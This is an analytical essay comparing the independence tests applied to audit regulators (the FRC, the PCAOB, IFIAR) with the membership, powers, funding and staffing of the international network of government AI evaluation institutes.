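One of Kingman's main objections was to how the FRC was funded. Its budget for 2018–19 was £36.3 million. Accountancy bodies paid about half, mostly because a statute or contract obliged them to, and companies that publish accounts paid the other half voluntarily. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) stated in its *Review of the Financial Reporting Council by Sir John Kingman* (2018) that it and the audit firms it licenses were together the largest single source of funds. Kingman feared that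 a regulator relying on voluntary payments would be slow to "bite the hand that feeds", and recommended a compulsory levy.

Kingman worried most about the voluntary half of the funding, but IFIAR's reviewers had the least reason to examine it. It came from companies outside the audit profession, so it would have raised no difficulty under IFIAR's test. The other half came from the profession and was mostly compulsory, so it would have been hard to call the profession's influence undue.

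The FRC's board easily met the other indicator. Most of its 14 members were not allowed to have practised as accountants or actuaries in the previous five years, and none was allowed to have practised as an auditor in the previous three. But the government chose only the chair and deputy chair, under an informal agreement, and the board's own nominations committee chose the other members. Between 2016 and 2018 the FRC had 21 vacancies on its board, councils and committees. It advertised one of them in the national press and used search firms for six. According to the BEIS review, it sometimes relied entirely on LinkedIn, its own website and the alumni networks of the four largest audit firms. Someone recruited through a firm's alumni network six years after leaving it would count as an outsider under both the FRC's rule and IFIAR's.

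The FRC also lacked power over the firms themselves. In 2016 the government had directed it to delegate as much as possible to professional bodies, so those bodies kept approving and registering audit firms. If FRC inspectors found poor work throughout a firm, the FRC could publish its concerns and pursue individual auditors, but it could not order the firm to change. The professional bodies could, but Kingman described them as, in effect, the firms' trade association. The FRC still met IFIAR's requirement on inspections because its own staff inspected the most important audits. IFIAR's current notes extend a member's responsibility to the measures that follow an inspection, and it is less clear whether the FRC of 2018 would have met that standard.

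Kingman objected to how loosely the FRC managed the conflicts of interest created by hiring people from the big firms. He did not object to the hiring itself, because regulators need experienced auditors, most of whom have worked at one of those firms, and all the FRC's foreign counterparts hire from them too. European law barred inspectors from inspecting a firm until three years after they had left it. For other staff, the FRC had only a general principle that they should not monitor a former employer. Managers had some discretion in applying this principle, and the FRC did not consistently record how they used it.

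He recommended that nobody at the new regulator should work on matters involving a past employer for the foreseeable future. He also wanted more inspectors who were as senior as audit partners and had recent experience of the work, because the firms took the American inspectors more seriously. These recommendations are in tension because there are only four big firms to recruit from, so each new partner-level inspector would have to stay away from about a quarter of the most important work.

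None of this proves capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Kingman found an "excessively consensual" regulator but did not trace any lenient decision to a deliberate effort by an audit firm. He also thought some critics overstated their case, and blamed successive governments for giving the FRC weak powers. His findings are stronger evidence of the FRC's poor defences than of control by the firms.

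### Reform without the promised law

The FRC changed a lot in the next few years, mostly without new legislation. In December 2022 it took over the registration of firms that audit public interest entities, and in October 2023 it fined KPMG a record £21 million over Carillion. Its leadership also now gets more outside scrutiny. In July 2026 the business secretary chose Dame Jayne-Anne Gadhia, a former chief executive of the bank Virgin Money, as the next chair. LBC's *Former Virgin Money boss picked as next chairwoman of UK's auditing watchdog* reported that she would first have to appear before a parliamentary committee, a step Kingman had recommended for the post.

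But Parliament never created ARGA. Blair McDougall (2026), the minister responsible, wrote to the House of Commons' business committee on 19 January about the government's plans for audit reform. The Institute for Government, a think tank, quotes him as calling the dropping of the proposals a "difficult decision" and describes the ministers' reasons as specious. It warns that the FRC could slip back under pressure from interested parties once politicians stop paying attention.

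Three weeks later Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said that the FRC would not become ARGA but that ministers still intended to give it a statutory basis when Parliament had time. She added that the regulator's name mattered less than its effectiveness (*Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority*, 2026). That is fair, but the bill would have changed more than the name. *FRC 'should be able to demand that firms share information'* (Hinks, 2026) reports that at her hearing in July, Gadhia asked for the power to demand information from firms under investigation and said that it should come with the statutory basis.

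Some of the old arrangements have lasted. Kingman complained that the FRC was responsible for overseeing actuaries but had no power to enforce that oversight. The Treasury decided to keep the oversight voluntary, in letters published in November 2026, a year after they were written (Wraight 2026, *Treasury rules out statutory regulation of actuaries and keeps FRC in charge*). The actuaries' own institute will still set ethical standards, and the FRC will set technical ones and investigate public-interest cases.

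Professional bodies still supervise many audits outside the most important group. In autumn 2026 the FRC took one such case, the audit of Manchester City football club, back from ICAEW after an independent commission found that the club had broken the Premier League's financial rules over nine seasons. The club denies wrongdoing and has appealed. The Legal 500's *Manchester City Audit* (2026) says that the FRC is making preliminary enquiries into the work of the auditor, BDO. The case shows that the FRC can step in when it wants to, but it did so only after the commission's findings. The chair of the parliamentary committee asked how ordinary audit supervision had missed the alleged misstatements for so long.

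The FRC probably behaves more independently in 2026 than it did in 2018, though the most prominent claims of improvement come from the FRC itself and from ministers who had just cancelled plans to replace it. Its legal foundations have changed much less. An assessor using only IFIAR's two indicators would have passed it in both years and seen almost no difference.

### Inspectors who went to work for KPMG

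On paper, the American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is better protected than the FRC because of its statute, its compulsory levy and the limit on accountants' seats. Its inspectors were also tough. They found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits (46 percent) they inspected for 2013, according to *SEC*, an Institutional Investor article on the case the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later brought.

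KPMG wanted better inspection results, and it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB supervisor who had helped inspect the firm. In *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, the SEC alleged that Sweet downloaded confidential inspection material before leaving the PCAOB that he thought might help him in his new job. It also alleged that he kept getting material from Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, until she joined KPMG too. Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB employee, then allegedly passed Holder information about planned inspections while he was looking for a job at KPMG.

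In its later order against the firm, the SEC found that senior people in KPMG's quality-control group had improperly obtained and used PCAOB information from 2015 to 2017, including lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and the criteria for choosing them. Inspectors check only a sample of a firm's audits. If the firm knows which files they will open, it can tidy those and leave the rest alone, and the results will then reveal little about its ordinary work. KPMG altered past audit work after receiving the information. The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) announced a settlement that also required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics and integrity controls. The penalty also covered cheating by KPMG staff on internal training exams.

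IFIAR's entry test could not have prevented the leak, because it has no rule on staff. A cooling-off period for people arriving from audit firms would not have helped either, since Sweet, Holder and Wada were going in the other direction.

A rule that kept inspectors from joining a firm for a year after inspecting it would have delayed Sweet and Holder and made their information less useful, because lists of planned inspections go out of date quickly, though the selection criteria may stay useful for longer. The rule would not have stopped Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB when he allegedly leaked information. To guard against leaks by current staff, a regulator needs to require them to report any approach they make to a firm about a job, then immediately take them off that firm's inspections and end their access to its files.

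A person willing to leak secrets might also hide a job application. All three already had a duty of confidentiality, so technical limits on who could open or copy inspection plans would probably have protected them better than another written promise. IFIAR's voluntary Core Principles call for a ban on conflicts of interest among staff, which comes close to addressing the problem, but an assessor would still have to check whether the regulator enforced the ban.

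KPMG's use of leaked lists suggests that the PCAOB's official judgements were hard to influence, because a firm that could persuade inspectors to overlook its mistakes would have had little need for stolen information. The weakness was that some PCAOB employees had more to gain in their careers from KPMG than from the PCAOB.

### A new board in Washington

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and transferred its duties to the SEC. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, found that the provision did not qualify for the process that lets budget bills pass with a simple majority, and Congress left it out of the final law.

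The merger would probably not have broken IFIAR's condition. The SEC is a government commission appointed by the president, and audit firms do not run it. Securities regulators already oversee auditors in other IFIAR jurisdictions, including the Netherlands and Australia. IFIAR would presumably have had to assess the SEC as a new member, and a reviewer might reasonably have asked whether inspections would slow during the move. But that question concerns capacity, which the two indicators of independence do not cover.

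The SEC then replaced most of the PCAOB's board. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. *Retired EY Partner Tapped to Lead PCAOB* (Bramwell) says that she resigned, while *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) says that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed her out. On 30 January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other members. Three members from the Biden years lost their seats, and George Botic, who had been acting chairman, stayed on the board.

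Logothetis spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms. Accounting Today's *SEC swears in new PCAOB chair and board members* says he retired in 2019 and has since chaired a bank's audit committee. American law requires an accountant who chairs the PCAOB to have been out of practice for at least five years, and Logothetis had been out for more than six. He would count as a non-practitioner under most cooling-off periods IFIAR's reviewers might choose. According to the PCAOB (2026), he called independent oversight of auditors "a critical pillar" of investor confidence when he took office.

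Four decades at one firm may still affect a person's judgement after six years away, and no cooling-off period can show whether they do. The rule is based on the assumption that loyalty fades with time, which is plausible for financial ties and hopes of a job, but less so for friendships or a settled view of what auditors can reasonably do. Logothetis could also be a demanding chairman because he knows how the firms work.

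The change of board bears more directly on independence from government. A 2010 Supreme Court ruling lets the SEC remove PCAOB members at will, and SEC chairs from both parties have used their influence over the board. In 2021, under a Democratic president, the SEC removed the chairman, William Duhnke. One of the new members, Mark Calabria, was working in the White House budget office when the SEC chose him, according to *SEC Appoints New PCAOB Board Members* (2026). In February, King & Spalding's *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis and Board Members Calabria and Laughton Sworn In* (2026) explained that another, Kyle Hauptman, had to wait to take his seat because he was still running the federal regulator of credit unions. IFIAR's entry test does not cover political interference, so the network could accept a complete change of board after every presidential election.

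IFIAR did not announce a suspension of the FRC or the PCAOB over any of these events. It had no obvious grounds for one, since neither regulator had clearly stopped meeting the entry criteria. Members may have raised concerns in private. The leak did no lasting damage to the PCAOB's standing among members, who elected Duane DesParte, one of its board members, as IFIAR's chair in 2021.

### Who decides what a good audit is?

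Reviews and court cases mostly record failures. Accounting researchers have also studied oversight boards in ordinary times, mainly through interviews and documents, and found industry influence that involved no misconduct.

In *Reining in Auditors*, Bertrand Malsch and Yves Gendron (2011) studied the Canadian Public Accountability Board, which took over the inspection of audit firms after Enron. In their account, based on interviews with people on both sides of the new system, the board was formally separate from the profession but still relied on expertise that came largely from the big firms. Inspectors have to decide whether an auditor gathered enough evidence, and auditing standards leave much of that to professional judgement. If the largest firms trained most of the inspectors, those firms' methods can become the standard for good work even when no one asks for favourable treatment.

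Kingman's advice to hire partner-level inspectors raises the same problem. They would be harder to fool but would also bring the firms' habits with them. A regulator can reduce this dependence by training its own inspectors from the start of their careers, but that takes years, and the firms can then recruit them, as KPMG did with Sweet.

In Ireland, the accountants' institutes, more than the firms, had to adjust to a new supervisory authority. *The Dynamics of a Regulatory Space Realignment* (Mary Canning and Brendan O'Dwyer, 2013) traces the strategies the institutes used in response to losing their old position. The law had put the authority in charge, but it and the institutes still had to work out how closely it would supervise them and on whose terms. A network that examines an applicant whose statute is new will therefore do so before much of this bargaining has taken place.

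*Transplanting Anglo-American Accounting Oversight Boards to a Diverse Institutional Context* (Constantinos Caramanis, Emmanouil Dedoulis and Stergios Leventis, 2015) describes a different problem in Greece, which adopted the foreign model of an independent board. Local politics and patronage made the Greek board work quite differently from the original. IFIAR's test would not detect political influence of this kind.

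Each study covers a single country, and interviews are better for showing how influence works than for measuring how much there is. People who lost a dispute over regulation may also exaggerate the winners' power. Still, regulators from Canada, Ireland and Greece are all members of IFIAR, so the studies describe the kind of body that passes its test.

### Does independence in law predict independence in practice?

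Political scientists have tried to answer this question by comparing many regulators. In *De Facto Independence after Delegation*, Martino Maggetti (2007) scored regulators in several western European countries from 0 to 1 on independence in law and on independence in practice. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which tests whether one condition is necessary or sufficient for another.

A regulator that scored 0.9 for its statute and 0.4 for its practice would count against the claim that a strong statute is enough for independence in practice. One with the scores reversed would count against the claim that a strong statute is necessary. Maggetti found too many exceptions to support either claim, a conclusion that he and Gilardi later repeated. Maggetti's method identifies combinations of conditions, so it does not produce a single figure for how much difference the law makes.

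Maggetti also found that older regulators and those active in European networks of regulators tended to be more independent in practice. This suggests that belonging to a network such as IFIAR might help a regulator become more independent after it joins, whatever the entry test achieves. But the sample was small, and regulators that are already independent may be freer to take part in networks.

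In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop were more positive about the law, finding that regulators with stronger legal protection were also more independent of politicians in practice. They treated turnover of agency heads as a sign of political interference, reasoning that a government that wants to control a regulator will replace its leader. By this measure, the PCAOB's recent changes of leadership would count against it.

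*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) examined more than 700 senior appointments at about 100 regulators in 16 western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the regulator had greater legal independence. This is probably because ministers who cannot give a regulator orders later have more reason to choose someone who will do what they want without being told.

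An audit firm could reason the same way. If the law stops it from controlling a board directly, it gains more from having sympathetic people nominated to the seats reserved for non-practitioners. However, Hanretty and Koop, and Ennser-Jedenastik, measured independence from politicians, so applying their findings to industry is a guess. Nobody has shown how well a majority of non-practitioners on an audit regulator's board predicts tougher inspections.

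### What a test on paper can do

The strongest reply to this evidence is that it covers only regulators that passed the test, so it does not show how they compare with those that failed. IFIAR keeps out self-regulating systems such as Hong Kong's old one, where the profession runs the regulator and has no need to influence it through careers or alumni networks. Even the FRC of 2018 was a considerable improvement on such systems.

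Excluding some bodies also makes the value of the test hard to measure. All of IFIAR's members have passed it, so they differ little on the things it covers, and comparing them cannot show how much those things matter. A researcher would also need inspection results from countries with self-regulating systems, which are the least likely to publish comparable figures.

A paper test works best for board membership and control of the budget, because both leave records that a reviewer in another country can check. Even on these points, IFIAR's test does not cover who nominates the board's outside members or whether audited companies can withhold funding. Reviewers could fill these gaps with little extra work by asking for the appointment rules and a breakdown of income by payer.

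Reviewers could also ask for written rules on staff, such as how long an inspector must wait before joining a firm and whether she must report a job offer. The PCAOB leak suggests that such rules matter at least as much as who sits on the board, although a copy of the rules would not show whether anyone follows them. Reviewers would learn more from a list of where inspectors worked before and after their time at the regulator, which the regulator could compile from its personnel records without naming anyone.

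Reliance on the firms for expertise is much harder to test. Almost every competent audit regulator employs people whom the big firms trained, so a rule against employing them would exclude good regulators as well as bad ones. A reviewer would have to read inspection files and judge whether the inspectors had challenged the firm's methods or merely checked that the firm had followed them. This review would need experienced auditors, most of whom would have trained at the same firms.

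## Who belongs to the network of AI institutes, and how do members get in?

The network of government AI institutes has the same ten members that launched it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments settled the list before the first meeting, and the network does not appear to have published any rule for admitting new members.

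These institutes test advanced AI systems, for example to see whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Most of its members do not regulate anyone, so it is a different kind of body from IFIAR or IOSCO.

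### How governments chose the ten

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed on a short founding text. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", but did not say what made a country a key partner. They also listed possible joint work, such as exchanging tests and sharing information about models, without committing anyone to it.

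Other papers from the summit describe the institutions that might take part. A UK Government press release refers to "publicly backed institutions" similar to Britain's own institute. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the summit's main declaration, calls for networks that could also include research programmes and "supervisory bodies", so a regulator would have fitted the description too. None of these descriptions mentions independence from AI companies.

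Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not join the network. In September 2024, the US secretaries of commerce and state confirmed that Kenya would take the last remaining place instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Microsoft funded the report.

CSIS gives no reason for the change. Germany and Italy may have been content to let the EU represent them, though France has its own seat despite also being represented by the EU. Kenya had not signed the statement of intent. It joined the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) a day later, but so did India, Indonesia, Chile and Nigeria, none of which got a seat. Kenya was the network's only African member, which may have appealed to a group that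 wanted to share AI's benefits with "countries at all stages of development".

A country could join without an institute. Shortly before the first meeting, two members, Kenya and Australia, had not clearly said whether they would create one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement*, which members adopted in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, allowed for this by referring to "government mandated offices" as well as institutes.

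Australia's government announced its institute on 25 November 2025, a year after joining the network. Ministerial papers in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) show officials expected to be able to test the most advanced models in-house by the end of April 2026. In the meantime, the department itself worked with the network, and Australian researchers contributed to joint tests. By July the new institute had helped write the network's guidance, according to the same department's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

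The AI network admitted Australia before the country's AI institute existed. IFIAR would not have admitted a country on these terms, even as an associate. Being less strict gained the AI network an active member, but it meant the network could not check the institute's independence before admitting Australia.

### From safety to measurement

At the San Francisco meeting, members agreed to work together on research, testing methods, the interpretation of results, and wider international participation. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta lets others download. They tested its general knowledge, performance in several languages, and tendency to make things up when it should rely on a supplied text. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the exercise showed that small differences in method can affect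 the results. Two institutes could therefore test the same model and report different abilities, which gives them a practical reason to agree on methods.

Members met again in San Diego on 4–5 December 2025 and adopted the present name. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

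The British and American governments describe the network's purpose differently. British ministers emphasise public trust in AI. The American standards agency NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its institute takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Both aims are compatible with better tests, but members with such different aims might disagree about which other countries to admit.

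The network published its first consensus document, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, in February 2026. Members agreed on eight points, including that testers should decide what they are measuring before they start and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They left five questions open, one of which was how much testers should publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

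More detailed guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) wrote it for third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models for businesses and governments. It covers automated tests, in which software marks a model's answers to existing sets of questions. It leaves out attempts to break through a model's safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing AI agents, and studies of whether a model makes people better at a task such as building a weapon.

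The guidance is therefore quite modest, though new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. Before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommended that members seek agreement on safety frameworks, which are AI companies' plans for managing serious risks. Members have so far concentrated on how to test models, which requires less from the companies. They intend to pay particular attention to AI agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

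### What the members are, and whom they can compel

The network's announcements list countries and the EU, but its members are particular offices, which differ in their place in government and in what they can do. A series of posts that includes *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), identifies several of these offices.

| Member | Body | Host | Legal form | Can it compel a developer? |
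|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Branch of the department, without statutory powers | No |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government institute | No |
| European Union | AI Office, through its safety unit | European Commission | Part of the Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act | Yes |
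| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Partnership of existing state bodies | No |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit of a government agency | No |
| Kenya | None named in the network's announcements | National government | Government representation | No |
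| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Unit of a government-funded research centre | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unit of a government-funded research institute | No |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Part of the ministry | No |
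| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | Part of a standards agency, working under the commerce secretary's direction | No |

The answers in the last column for Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea come from CSIS's 2024 review of members' stated functions. Only the EU had a regulatory role. The review is also the source for the hosts listed for Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Some of these arrangements may have changed since.

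The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. If the Japanese institute's tests reveal a dangerous capability, the institute can tell the developer and its own government, whereas the AI Office can use the same finding in an enforcement case. CSIS saw the EU's powers as a reason for the United States to take part, since most of the companies the EU's rules would affect are American and the network let US officials talk directly to the people writing those rules.

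Australia's institute has less power than early descriptions suggested. iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* reported that the government wanted it to be an industry watchdog that would ensure companies complied with the law. Three months later, officials told ministers that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body". It advises the regulators that enforce Australian law.

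Britain's institute tests unreleased models only when their developers agree. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the US government had asked American developers not to give the institute early access to new models, then reversed the request (Reuters account in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Anthropic had stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model because of the request. If the reports are right, one member's government cut off another member's access to a model, and the British institute had no legal power to require that access.

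The American institute helps industry develop voluntary standards. Other parts of the US government may be more forceful. Reuters reported that President Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. A government can therefore place duties on AI companies that its institute has no power to enforce.

IFIAR's wording is awkward to apply to the AI network because nine of the network's ten members do not oversee AI companies in the legal sense. They test the companies' products, but they can still be too close to those companies.

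### How members make decisions

The network's published statements do not appear to contain an admission criterion, a voting rule, a second tier of membership or a procedure for leaving. The US Department of Commerce said in November 2024 that members would discuss governance and structure in San Francisco, but they do not seem to have published the outcome. The department called the ten "initial members", which suggests it expected more to join.

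CSIS wrote before that meeting that the network worked by consensus or opt-in because nobody had chosen another system. Opt-in lets members that want to run a joint test go ahead while the others stay out. This suits research but does not settle who may join, because a country that joins becomes a member for everyone. If members decide on admission by consensus, any one of them can keep a country out, which no single member of IFIAR can do.

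The United States was the network's first chair. Britain became Network Coordinator in December 2025, and its institute says it holds the role "in 2026", so the post may be for a year. There is no public account of how members choose the coordinator or whether the coordinator has any say over applications. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* calls the San Diego gathering a "Directors' meeting", so the heads of the institutes probably make the main decisions.

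There seems to be no public record of a country applying to join or of the network refusing one. Germany and Italy come closest to such a case, but it is unclear whether they wanted seats and failed to get them. India hosted an AI summit in February 2026 at which the network planned to meet, but India was not on the list of members in July. Countries may have made enquiries in private.

Interest in the network's work extends beyond its members. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which recognises the network's potential role in making test methods and results more comparable and accessible across regions. Five of the nine, Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, are not listed as members in their own right, and the declaration does not explain how they could join.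 Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom also signed, but the United States did not.

### Companies at the meetings

AI companies attend the network's meetings but are not members. Leading developers attended the 2024 meeting in San Francisco, along with academics, civil-society groups and scientists from governments outside the network. Industry representatives also attended the meetings in San Diego in 2025 and Seoul in 2026. The open questions in the February 2026 document came from discussions between members and the AI industry, so companies have helped shape the agenda.

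Some industry money has also supported the network's research plans. In 2024 the AI Safety Fund, a non-profit collaboration between leading developers and philanthropic donors, promised $1 million for work on the network's research agenda on synthetic content, such as fake images and recordings. This was part of more than $11 million in funding, most of it from governments. The fund has its own administrators, and its money was for research, not for running the network.

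Unlike IFIAR, the AI network has no published rule for closing sessions to outsiders. Its members may well meet alone when they discuss unreleased models or security weaknesses, and may have done so at the directors' meeting in San Diego. Without a public rule, a company cannot know which sessions are closed to it, and a member cannot be sure that competitors of the company it is testing will be excluded.

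Companies also have a stake in the network's technical advice. The July guidance recommends adjusting prompts and settings when testers want to know the most a model can do, because a model may perform much better with suitable instructions than under its default settings. A developer that wanted its model to look less dangerous would prefer testers to put less effort into these adjustments. There is no public evidence that any company has argued for weaker guidance. Developers often know best how to get good performance out of their own models, so members that excluded them altogether would probably write worse tests.

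## Would today's AI institutes pass an independence test?

The UK institute, the US center and the EU's AI Office would probably all pass IFIAR's two indicators of independence, because governments run them and taxpayers fund them. But the indicators do not cover who works for a regulator or how it gets the material it examines. The British and American bodies rely heavily for both staff and material on the companies whose models they test.

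IFIAR offers no standard for staff or access, so the verdicts below use a simple standard for each. An institute passes on staff if public rules bar staff from work on companies they have ties to and there is some evidence that managers apply those rules. It passes on access if a developer cannot stop a test by refusing to cooperate.

| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
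| Governing body | Pass, but untested: it has no board of its own | Pass, but untested: it has no board of its own | Pass, but untested: it has no board of its own |
| Funding | Pass: public budget, and developers' money goes to outside researchers | Pass: public budget, though a small one | Pass: public budget |
| Staff | Cannot be judged: the chair's terms are public, but there is little to show how the institute handles other conflicts | Cannot be judged: federal ethics law applies, but outsiders cannot see how the center applies it | Cannot be judged for employees; its scientific panel has good public rules |
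| Access | Fail: developers supply models voluntarily | Fail: developers supply models voluntarily | Pass on paper: the Commission has legal powers |

### Passing without a board

IFIAR's first indicator requires most members of a regulator's governing body to come from outside the industry. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the UK's science and technology ministry, so it answers to ministers and senior civil servants. It meets the requirement only trivially, because it has no governing body of its own.

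The British institute has a chair, a vice-chair and an advisory board. Ian Hogarth, whom the institute listed as chair in mid-2026, is a partner in the venture capital firm Plural. If a reviewer treated the chair as part of the institute's governance, they would then have to decide whether an investor counts as a practitioner. An investor in AI companies may gain or lose more from a test result than most of those companies' employees, but IFIAR wrote its definition of a practitioner for audit firms, which in most countries do not have outside investors of this kind.

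The US center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Department of Commerce. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October 2026 that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited two White House officials to help manage it. All of them hold government posts, so the center passes too. The campaign group Public Citizen claims in *How Industry Insiders Are Running the Department of Commerce* that more than a quarter of President Trump's senior appointees at the department have apparent conflicts of interest. That figure covers the whole department, and a quarter would not break a majority rule anyway.

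The center passes despite a chaotic year. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that a Commerce Department official, Arvind Raman, would take over temporarily. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center still had no permanent leader. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the government had asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. These events would count heavily in a test of independence from politicians, but IFIAR's indicators concern only industry.

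The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so it also passes without a reviewer having a board to examine.

### Public budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute says it gets £66 million a year from the government and has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. The US center gets about $10 million, which WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* calls about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had earlier put British funding at almost six times the American figure. The AI Office draws on the EU budget.

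None of this money comes from AI companies, so at first sight all three pass the funding indicator. The American budget is small for testing such complex products, but IFIAR's entry test does not require sufficient funding.

### The Alignment Project

The British institute also runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project, with money from companies whose models it tests. The programme began in July 2025 with £15 million and pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. According to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, agreed to give researchers free credits for experiments. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also provide computing resources.

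OpenAI and Microsoft began funding the AI Security Institute's alignment research in February 2026. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a total of £27 million, of which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or about 21 percent. OpenAI's contribution was also nearly half of the £12 million in new funding announced that month. The institute did not break down the contributions from Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic, so the companies' combined share could be much larger.

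OpenAI's contribution appears to be voluntary, so the company could stop paying after an unwelcome test result. But that money is for researchers at universities and non-profits, so the institute would still have its £66 million and could still pay its testers. In 2018, by contrast, the British audit regulator needed voluntary payments for its own budget.

A funder might also influence what researchers study. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals before it chose 60. The institute does not mention any role for the funders in its account of this process. OpenAI and Microsoft joined publicly when the institute named the winners, so they probably had little say in the first round, unless they were already involved privately. They had more opportunity to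 influence the second round, which the institute planned to open that summer.

Two of the seven advisers named in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* have ties to developers. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter sat on OpenAI's board when the project began. The government says the advisory board leads the project but does not say whether it influences individual grants. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. LawZero is not part of the industry, and Bengio may have stepped aside from the decision, but a reviewer would want a record that he did.

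The grants do not look like favours to the funders. One went to LawZero, which is working on a system with as little agency as possible, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI agents. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help people control AI. Better alignment research benefits everyone, including AI companies.

Joint funding of this kind is probably not undue influence under IFIAR's indicator, so the British institute passes. The main doubt is whether its managers would hesitate to embarrass OpenAI in a test report just before asking it to contribute again. Such hesitation would be hard to detect, and there is no public evidence of it. The Alignment Project lists the AI institutes of Canada and Australia among its other funders, so the same doubt applies to them, but more weakly because they do not run the project.

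A public funder can also have industry ties. ARIA, the British government's research agency, also supports the project, and Matt Clifford took a job at Anthropic while he was ARIA's chair. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he left ARIA in September 2026 and that the safeguards for his two roles lasted only five days. Members of Parliament asked how the conflict had got through official checks. A list of funders that showed ARIA only as a government body would not have revealed the conflict.

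### Where the testers used to work

In mid-2026 the British institute's chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led OpenAI's governance team. She left the full-time post of chief technology officer at the end of September to become the institute's vice-chair and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US center, used to lead work on aligning OpenAI's models.

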